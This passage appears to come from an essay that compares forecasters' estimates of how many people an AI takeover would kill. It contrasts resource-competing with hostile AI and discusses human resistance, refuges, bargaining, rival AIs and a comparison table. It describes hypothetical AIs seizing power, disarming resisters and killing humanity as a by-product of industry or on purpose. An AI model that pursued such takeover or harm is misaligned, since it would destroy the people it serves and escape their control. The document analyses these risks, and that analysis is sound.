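His table does allow a rough check on how often each cause would leave no survivors. When industrial expansion kills a large share of people, it kills everyone in 15 cases out of 25, or 60 per cent. For an active wish to kill, the figure is 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. These guesses are too rough to establish a ten-point difference, but they don't suggest that industrial expansion would tend to leave survivors. In the extinction records, by contrast, competitors did great damage but rarely drove a species extinct.

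He expects that an AI with all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. Its lack of hostility would not protect people. His overall figures are lower because he believes most AIs wouldn't be completely indifferent.

### Whether people would fight back

Levin thinks an AI's industry is unlikely to kill people passively. If people learned that its factories were about to make the oceans boil, they would fight as hard as they could. Either they would beat the AI before it became too strong, or it would set out to exterminate them. For billions to die passively, he argues, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to stop its factories from killing them afterwards. He thinks it would also have to disarm them almost instantly.

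If Levin is right, an AI that competed with people for resources and threatened their survival would seldom remain just a competitor, because people would defend themselves and give it a reason to become hostile.

He also doubts that an AI would kill about half of humanity and stop. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. He compares this to airline accidents, where most kill nobody and many of the rest kill everyone on board.

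The comparison with aircraft is weak because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, but people are spread across the world, and disasters have often killed a large fraction of them and spared the rest. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. The point about hospitals and power grids is better, since a modern city would run out of food and clean water soon after its electricity failed.

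The argument about fighting back is strong for a sudden threat but weaker for a slow one. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people lose their jobs and most of their political influence before they lose their food. By the time some of them rebel, the machines greatly outnumber them and quickly defeat them. An AI could also capture or disarm people who resisted. Armies have usually not killed everyone on the losing side, but they often wanted the losers' labour or taxes, and an AI might want neither.

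Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people. He gives 29 per cent to extinction or a few survivors living as if in a zoo, and 8 per cent to anything in between. Unlike Greenblatt's estimates, these don't assume a takeover. If AI did take over, Levin estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die on average.

Levin's 89 per cent and Greenblatt's 50 probably differ partly because they define takeover differently. Levin's figure can be reproduced by counting as takeovers only the 37 per cent of outcomes in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and assuming that about half of humanity dies in the middle group. If he calculated it that way, he left out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Greenblatt includes them, which lowers his average.

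### Different rankings of the causes

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly an even chance of killing billions of people, but he ranks the causes differently from Greenblatt. He puts war between AIs first. He then lists weak AIs that kill people during a takeover, and AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival, such as a dislike of people or a wish to turn the Earth into a data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing people for resources out of complete indifference.

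Christiano and Greenblatt rank the causes differently at least partly because they group them differently. Greenblatt's largest cause, industrial expansion, includes AIs that wreck the Earth because they are racing one another or are impatient. Christiano counts the race under war and the impatience under preferences. An AI that strips farmland to keep up with its rival has no aim concerning people, so war, Christiano's leading cause, is partly resource competition too. His ranking is evidence against complete indifference as the main danger, but much weaker evidence about whether hostile AIs would kill more people than competing ones.

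The estimates are also unstable. In the discussion of Soares's essay, another commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. When asked why it was so high, the commenter lowered it to about a third, and later to about 20 per cent, while giving a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die. The first estimate fell by more than half without any new observations, so it can't be very precise.

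Polls don't yet help much. At the end of 2025, an online poll asked how likely advanced AI was to cause mass loss of life. It was put to people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the median answer from the 12 who chose to take part was 15 per cent. The question also didn't assume a takeover, so the answer isn't comparable with Greenblatt's.

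Greenblatt describes his own notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative. He says that whether a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people or 90 per cent shouldn't usually change how people respond, since both are terrible. That is fair advice for deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but it helps less with choosing precautions, because a bunker stocked for a pandemic would be little use if there were no farmland left.

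### The two threats side by side

An AI that competes with humans for resources would differ from a hostile one in ways that matter for human survival. The table assumes that both are much stronger than people and that the competing AI does not yet have a reason to kill them.

| | Resource-competing AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of survivors | None | Continues for as long as survivors matter to its aim |
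| Effect of refuges | They work while the AI has no use for the place and people can still live there | They buy time if hidden, and may last if the AI wanted only to remove a threat |
| Warning given | Probably years of lost land, rising prices or heat | Possibly none, because surprise helps the attacker |
| Scope for bargaining | Good while people have something it wants | Almost none if killing is the goal, and some if people can remove its reason to kill |
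| Speed | As fast as industry can grow, so probably years or decades | Perhaps months with an engineered disease |
| Several rival AIs | They may race for land and energy, or compete to trade with people | More chances that one attacks, but others might defend people |

In most rows, the competitor looks less dangerous than the hostile AI, but its longer warning helps only if people can act on it. A hostile AI that attacked too soon could give a more useful warning, because its failed takeover might kill many people but leave the survivors in charge, alarmed and able to shut similar systems down. Early signs of competition, such as rising food prices, are easier to blame on something else.

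The best refuge also depends on the threat. People hiding from a competitor would want a place where it had no reason to build, such as a cold, cloudy valley without useful minerals. Against an AI worried that people would build a rival, living without computers might matter more than location, since a farming village can't build a superintelligence. Neither refuge would help much against an AI that wanted everyone dead and could search the whole planet.

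Having several AIs could help people if people had something to trade or if one of the AIs was willing to protect them. But rivalry between powerful groups has often done little to help weaker ones. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still took over other people's countries. AIs might likewise fight over how to divide the Earth but agree to leave none of it for people.

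If people wanted to bargain with a competing AI by threatening its power stations, they would be safest doing it while the AI still depended on human help, because it would then lose more by fighting than by agreeing to terms. Once it no longer needed their help, the same threat would be more likely to provoke an attack.
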